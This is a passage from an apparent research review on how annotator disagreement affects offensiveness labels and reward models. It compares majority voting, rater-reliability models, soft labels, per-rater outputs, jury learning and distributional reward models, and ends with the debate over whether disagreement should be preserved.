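| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Each rater separately | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues argue that majority voting causes the drop in accuracy on disputed posts and that no later step can repair it. However, accuracy here means matching the majority label, even for the models trained on other labels. When three raters split two to one, a randomly chosen rater matches the majority only 67% of the time. The raters' match rate therefore falls by 33 points between unanimous and disputed posts, while the first model's falls by only 22.

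The confidence results are better evidence against majority labels. The model trained on majority labels was more confident in its wrong answers than the one trained on soft labels, though by only six points. Confidence dropped more for the third model, but partly because averaging many outputs that disagree automatically lowers it.

The study also doesn't establish that the outvoted raters held different values. Raters highlighted the words that led them to their labels, and in 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, the two raters' highlights overlapped by at least half. This makes misreading less likely, but a rater who wavers between "offensive" and "hate speech" would probably highlight the same slur whichever label they chose. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three ratings per post, with no information about the raters, cannot separate firm differences from noise.

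### How stable are the labels when the raters change?

No published study appears to have redrawn the raters of an offensiveness dataset and counted how many labels change under majority vote, Dawid-Skene and a severity model. The available evidence mainly concerns the number of raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimates how many ratings per item are needed to compare two systems reliably. On one error measure, the best number rose from 40 to 100 for DICES and from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset once the simulation allowed for each rater's behaviour across items. Simple formulas leave out this behaviour, although one strict person who rates many items shifts many labels together.

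Small panels can also bias a result in one direction. Yue and Vance estimated how much more likely a reply is to be toxic when the comment it answers is toxic. The ratio fell from 2.39 with the majority vote of all available raters to 2.10 with three raters per comment and 1.63 with one, because random label flips hid part of the relationship. The ratio was also 1.63 with two raters, presumably because breaking ties at random removes the benefit of the second rater.

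### Can a consistent minority look unreliable?

The main objection to Dawid-Skene and MACE is that they measure reliability by agreement. Suppose a fifth of raters belong to a group that, like the other raters, catches 90% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. But the group also labels as toxic most of a set of 100 comments that the other raters consider harmless. If the method treats the other raters as correct on those comments, the group's false-alarm rate appears to be about 16%. Each "toxic" label from the group then multiplies the estimated odds that a comment is toxic by about 6 instead of 18, even on comments unrelated to the dispute. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warns that weighting raters by their agreement with the majority could marginalise some views more than majority vote does.

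*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski et al., 2025) tested filters of this kind on DICES by checking whether they caught the 19 raters the dataset's creators had removed for poor work. Filtering by MACE or average kappa worked best when it removed only 2% to 4% of raters, or about two to five people. Removing many more classified raters less accurately than keeping everyone, and it moved average ratings away from those of the reliable raters. Most unreliable raters were statistically similar to the reliable ones. Filters based on agreement work best against random answers, but the unreliable raters who stood out tended to repeat one answer, which made them less random than reliable raters.

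This supports the objection to filtering, but a team can still remove people who give every conversation the same label. Fleisig and colleagues recommend also checking how long raters take and how they answer test questions with clear answers. The objection is weaker if raters are applying a written policy, because even consistent dissent may be a mistake. The team then needs experts to determine the correct labels, since a majority can also misread the policy.

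Ivey and colleagues' NUTMEG extends MACE by estimating a separate correct label for each group of raters. In simulations, majority vote, Dawid-Skene and MACE increasingly missed the minority's view as the groups diverged, while NUTMEG mostly recovered it. The simulations assume that everyone in a group shares one view, which is far from true of offensiveness ratings. NUTMEG brought no significant improvement on POPQUORN's offensiveness data. It also needs many ratings from small groups. If a group made up 10% of the pool, even 15 ratings per item would give lower accuracy than five give for a group of 30%. A team that needs a single label must still choose between the groups.

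A severity adjustment avoids part of the problem, because a consistently strict rater keeps full influence. Kennedy and colleagues argue that raters need to be consistent but need not agree. However, raters who are strict only about insults to their own group fit the model poorly, and the project used measures of fit to help decide which raters to remove.

Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to those learned from majority votes. The rules can only make a text look more unsafe, so adding them would not help people whose harmless speech outsiders flag too often.

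### What has to change during collection

Combining ratings can't remove an error that affects all of them equally, so the team has to collect the ratings in a way that makes the error vary between them. For order effects, it can do this by shuffling the items separately for each rater.

A team can treat the question format in the same way by dividing the raters of each text among several formats. With m formats and k raters,

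variance of the mean rating = shared variance / m + individual variance / k

In the earlier example, ratings had a standard deviation of 5 points across formats and 20 points across individuals. Splitting 100 raters evenly among five formats, instead of giving them all the same one, would reduce the standard deviation of the mean from 5.4 points to 3 without extra ratings. No published experiment appears to have tested this on offensiveness data, and using several formats can't correct a flawed definition that they all share.

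Weighting can correct for a rater pool with the wrong mix of people, if the team knows which groups differ and what the mix should be. It also makes the label somewhat less precise. If a pool has nine lenient and three strict raters, and the two groups are weighted equally, the 12 ratings are about as precise as nine unweighted ones.

Asking raters which of two texts is worse avoids differences in how strict they are, since a strict rater and a lenient one can give the same answer. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) also found this method more robust to inattentive raters than majority vote. The comparisons produce a ranking, so the team still has to decide where "toxic" begins.

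Harvey and colleagues stress that the remedy depends on the source of the problem. Removing raters, for example, does not fix vague instructions. The table compares the methods across four sources of instability.

| Method | Random flips | Rater severity | Pool shifts | Instrument shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Reduces | Averages out in part | No effect on the cause | Magnifies near an even split |
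| Average with a threshold | Reduces | Averages out in part | No | No |
| Unanimous items only | Reduces, but loses borderline items | Averages out in part | No | No |
| More raters | Reduces further | Averages out further | No | No |
| Dawid-Skene and MACE | Reduces, with less weight on erratic raters | Largely corrects | No, and may discount a minority | No |
| Rasch model | Reduces by averaging | Corrects if equal for all texts | No | No |
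| Separate random order for each rater | No | No | No | Spreads out order effects |
| Several question formats | No | No | No | Reduces differences between the formats |
| Weighted rater pool | Slightly increases | No | Corrects for the chosen groups | No |
| Pairwise comparisons | Reduces if each text has many | Largely avoids | No | No |

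## What is gained by training on the disagreement itself?

Models trained on individual ratings are somewhat better at estimating how opinion divides than models trained on majority votes, but they rarely make better yes-or-no decisions. The gains are largest in predicting what particular people would say. All the main methods learn any shift in judgment that the raters share.

### Soft labels

Suppose three of five raters call a comment toxic and the classifier gives it a score of s. The soft-label loss is

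−0.6 ln(s) − 0.4 ln(1 − s)

which is lowest at s = 0.6. The majority label gives a loss of −ln(s), which keeps falling until s reaches 1. If the current score is 0.9, the majority label pushes it up and the soft label pushes it down. On the log-odds scale, the downward push is three times as strong (0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, against 1 − 0.9 = 0.1).

Treating the five ratings as five separate examples gives the same average loss. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) points out that drawing one label at random in proportion to the votes, on each pass through the data, also gives the same average loss.

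Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tested soft labels on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether comments in that dialect were sexist, and they disagreed on 34% of the comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic relatives of BERT in three ways: on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate output for each rater. None of the 16 comparisons with majority-label training showed a statistically significant change in F1. The predicted share of raters who would call a comment sexist was off by an average of 25.4 percentage points with majority labels, 24.3 with soft labels and 23.5 with separate outputs.

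Soft labels mainly made the models less confident about everything. Predictions moved closer to the raters' split on contested comments in seven of eight tests, and further from it on unanimous comments in six. The models hardly learned which comments were contested. When they ranked comments by how likely raters were to disagree, their AUC was 0.60 to 0.66, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for a simple word-count classifier. This fits the results of Muhumuza and colleagues, whose soft labels reduced confidence in wrong answers without improving accuracy.

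### A separate output for each rater

*Dealing with Disagreements* describes a model that predicts each rater's answer separately. A shared BERT model converts the text into a list of 768 numbers, and a small layer for each rater j converts those numbers into Pⱼ, the probability of each answer from that rater. The loss for a text is

−Σ ln Pⱼ(rater j's actual answer)

summed over the raters who labelled it. A rater's answers adjust that rater's own layer and the shared model, so each output also benefits from texts that its rater never saw. After training, all the outputs vote on a new text.

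On 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled for hate speech by 18 raters, this model predicted the majority label with an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. The precision and recall figures imply that the majority-trained model flagged about 39% more posts than the raters' majority did, while the other model flagged only about 2% more. Raising the majority-trained model's threshold might therefore have narrowed the F1 gap.

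The results for emotions in Reddit posts were mixed. With all 82 raters, separate outputs did better on only two of six emotions. With just the 53 raters who had given more than 1,000 labels, separate outputs did better on four, but the ranges of scores largely overlapped.

F1 on the Gab posts also varied less when the researchers repeated the experiment (a standard deviation of 0.2 points, compared with 1.2). Every repetition used the same ratings, so the smaller variation shows that the model was less sensitive to chance in training and data splitting. It doesn't show how much the model would change with new raters.

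A model with a separate output for each rater needs many ratings from each person, and *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) identifies the small number of ratings per person as a key limitation. One remedy is to group raters who tend to agree and model each group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that this outperformed both training on majority votes and modelling each rater separately.

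### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the operator of a classifier choose whose opinions decide. The operator describes the people who should fill twelve seats, such as six women and six men, and the system then takes four steps:

1. It converts the comment, each rater's identity and the groups each rater belongs to into lists of numbers.
2. From these, it predicts the toxicity score, from 0 to 4, that each rater in the dataset would give the comment.
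3. It draws many juries that fit the description and averages the predicted scores within each jury.
4. It reports the median of those averages and how many of the juries would have ruled the other way.

The technique is similar to how a streaming service predicts what someone will think of a film from the opinions of people with similar tastes. The training data came from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, in which most of the 17,280 raters judged only 20 comments each.

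| What the model knew about the rater | Average error in predicting one rater's score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard classifier) | 0.90 |
| Groups only | 0.81 |
| Groups and individual identity | 0.61 |

About two thirds of the improvement came from knowing the individual rater, which fits the finding that demographic variables explain only a small share of the variation. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. Part of the gain may come only from learning how strict each rater is. Gordon and colleagues cite evidence that a fixed correction for each rater already makes such predictions much more accurate, but they did not include this simpler method in their comparison.

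The jury model also predicted the average score of ten actual raters better than the standard classifier did (an error of 0.27, against 0.41), but it had an advantage because it was given the identities of the ten people who had rated the comment.

Sixteen moderators of online communities designed juries in which non-white jurors had 2.9 times the representation they had in the original data. The juries' classifications differed from a standard classifier's in 14% of cases, though some of that difference may come from the two models rather than the choice of jurors.

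### What does ordinary preference training converge to?

Reward models have a similar problem when raters want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or which question they were answering. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, ordinary Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

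Suppose the chatbot could also refuse the request for a joke about a bald colleague. Sixty percent of raters prefer the teasing joke, then the printer joke, then the refusal. The other 40% prefer the printer joke, then the refusal, then the teasing joke.

| Response | Preferred to the teasing joke | Preferred to the printer joke | Preferred to the refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teasing joke | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
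| Printer joke | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores the printer joke highest, although most raters prefer the teasing one. If the team had left the refusal out of the comparisons, the teasing joke would have come first. A reward model's ranking can therefore change when a team compares a different set of responses, even if no rater's opinion changes.

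Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer the refusal to the printer joke, the printer joke's average would fall to 40% and the teasing joke would win.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. A few raters who would be badly hurt by the teasing joke count no more than the same number with a mild preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always correctly rank responses by average benefit using such comparisons alone.

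### Predicting a spread of scores

Their alternative is a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version, each response has a mean μ and a spread σ, and

P(rater prefers A to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training then works as it does for an ordinary reward model. Another version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores.

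The spread of scores can be hard to estimate from preferences alone. If 69% of raters prefer A to B, the mean scores could be 0.5 points apart with a combined spread of 1, or one point apart with a combined spread of 2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding coarse quality labels, such as "good", "normal" and "bad".

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained their models on HH-RLHF, where some comparisons record which response was more helpful and others which was more harmless. The models received no information about which of these two questions the raters had answered. The researchers then tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

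| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions rank each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted scores. A response with a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 1.0 has a 1st percentile of −1.33, so it ranks below one with a mean of 0.2 and a spread of 0.3, whose 1st percentile is −0.50.

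Predicting the spread did not help by itself. Both distributional models preferred harmful responses more often than the standard model did until the researchers added caution. Caution also penalises harmless responses that divide people for other reasons, such as length.

The disagreement in this test came from mixing two questions, not from people having different views of what is offensive. There is some evidence that the approach also detects disagreement between people. Zhang and colleagues' model identified contested pairs better than a standard model did, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that predicted scores form several peaks more often when raters disagree more.

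### How well can current models predict a split?

Recent results are modest. In the 2025 edition of Learning With Disagreements, a public competition, 15 teams predicted how raters would divide and what individual raters would answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the four datasets, which cover sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. The 2023 edition covered hate speech, misogyny and offensiveness.

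Irony is the closest of the four to offensiveness rating, because raters gave yes-or-no judgments of replies on social media. The winning system's predicted shares were off by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for predicting the most common split every time. It got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer.

The three best systems predicted individual answers, then combined them into shares. In the winning system, most of the gain came from showing a language model each rater's earlier answers, and demographic information had a negligible effect. All the raters in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test how well the systems would predict new people's answers.

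*Using LLMs and Preference Optimization for Agreement-Aware HateWiC Classification* (Loftus, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of about 4,000 example sentences from Wiktionary. Three people judged whether a term in each sentence was hateful. Llama 3 models with eight billion parameters predicted the majority answer with an average F1 of up to 0.76. When the task was to predict whether all, most, few or none of the raters had found the term hateful, the best F1 was 0.31.

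The second task is harder partly because three raters give a noisy count. If the true shares follow a beta distribution that matches the dataset's average and level of agreement, even a model that predicted every share exactly would pick the right category only about 62% of the time. The best model scored 39%, and always answering "none" would have scored 33%, so most of the shortfall from 62% comes from model error.

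Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, had more success with opinion surveys, where many people answer each question. Jo trained a small Llama model with the soft-label loss to match the percentage of respondents who chose each answer. On new questions, the average distance from the real percentages fell from 0.22 to 0.13 (0 is a perfect match). Making the untrained model less confident by a fixed factor reduced it to 0.17, so more than half of the gain did not depend on learning which questions divide people. Training on answers from a quiz show also made the model somewhat worse at creative writing.

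Complicated methods may not be worth the effort. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large 2025 study in which soft labels and individual ratings outperformed more complex approaches. It adds that the usual scores for such models measure how well they match the raters' split, not whether they make good decisions.

### Do these methods limit instability or record it?

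Training on the disagreement limits the effect of a single changed answer, which moves a soft label slightly but can flip a majority label. Jury learning also makes the result depend less on which few people happened to see a comment, because it predicts the answers of many others.

Training on the disagreement does not limit a shift that all the raters share. If new instructions make every rater stricter, soft labels keep the full shift, and each rater's separate output becomes stricter too, as does any jury drawn from them.

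Measured disagreement is itself unstable when there are few raters. If 60% of people find a comment offensive, the share among three raters has a standard error of 28 percentage points. About 28% of three-rater panels would be unanimous, and the comment would enter the dataset as uncontested. Training averages out much of this noise across similar comments, but the noise remains in any list of contested comments compiled from the ratings.

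A soft label also looks the same whether a minority of annotators firmly disagrees or annotators waver in their judgments. Siththaranjan and colleagues likewise include random inconsistency in their definition of hidden context, so a wide spread of scores does not show that annotators' values differ.

A model with a separate output for each rater can in principle distinguish a rater's firm views from random flips, because only firm views recur across similar texts. This takes many labels per rater. The Gab raters gave about 4,800 each on average. With only 20 ratings of similar comments, the estimate of how often a rater calls them toxic would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

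The share of disagreement that reflects lasting differences of opinion varies between datasets. Bazaid and Zubiaga had raters judge 96 comments a second time, and the raters gave the same answer 93.4% of the time. Any two raters disagreed on about 23% of comments in the full dataset, so raters' inconsistency with their own earlier answers might account for roughly three tenths of the disagreement. For the offensive-language ratings that Abercrombie and colleagues collected, the same calculation gave about four fifths. Bazaid and Zubiaga selected their raters through pilot rounds and gave them detailed guidelines, which probably explains much of the difference. A team that trains on soft labels can't know which dataset its own resembles unless it has raters judge some items twice.

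None of these experiments retrained a model on ratings from new people, which would measure its stability directly.

### Should a filter preserve disagreement?

Some researchers want to keep disagreement whether or not it improves a model. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for differences that arise because people see things differently or because several answers are plausible, and argued that discarding them loses information. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue that preserving this variation should be an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), even at extra cost, because it reflects the plurality of human values. They exclude errors such as misread instructions, but acknowledge that errors are difficult to tell apart from human label variation in practice.

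One argument for a single written rule is that writers need to know in advance what they may post, and that similar comments should get the same treatment. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), participants overwhelmingly agreed that good moderation is principled and consistent. Raters' own opinions are also a poor guide to what a rule requires. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Arab raters who judged 448 Facebook posts would personally have kept about 12% of the posts they thought broke the company's standards. Röttger and colleagues found that detailed guidelines can remove most of the disagreement among raters.

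Xu and colleagues' best reply is that a binding decision doesn't require erasing dissent. Courts issue one ruling by majority and publish the dissenting opinions, which later courts can use. A platform could similarly remove a comment, record that two of five raters would have kept it, and consult that record in an appeal or when it revises the rule. Someone also has to write the rule, and many participants in *Content Moderation Futures* blamed inconsistent moderation on global policies that ignore cultural differences.

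Defenders of a single rule can answer that preserving disagreement also requires a rule, because someone must decide which disagreements are acceptable. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) notes that researchers usually leave those limits unstated. A soft label gives full weight to raters who see nothing wrong with a racist post because they hold racist beliefs. A jury avoids this only if the operator decides who sits on it. Personal filters don't remove the need for a rule either, since a comment that one reader chooses to see may still harm the person it attacks.

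When a platform uses a filter to apply a published policy, the argument for one rule seems stronger than the argument for keeping individual ratings. The reverse seems true when the platform writes or revises the policy. Reward models often learn from choices that no policy covers, such as which of two harmless jokes is funnier, and a single standard is harder to justify for those choices. In both cases, a team that wants to send contested texts to human reviewers should rely on real ratings where it has them, because the models that Bazaid and Zubiaga tested were only slightly better at finding contested comments than a count of the comments' words.
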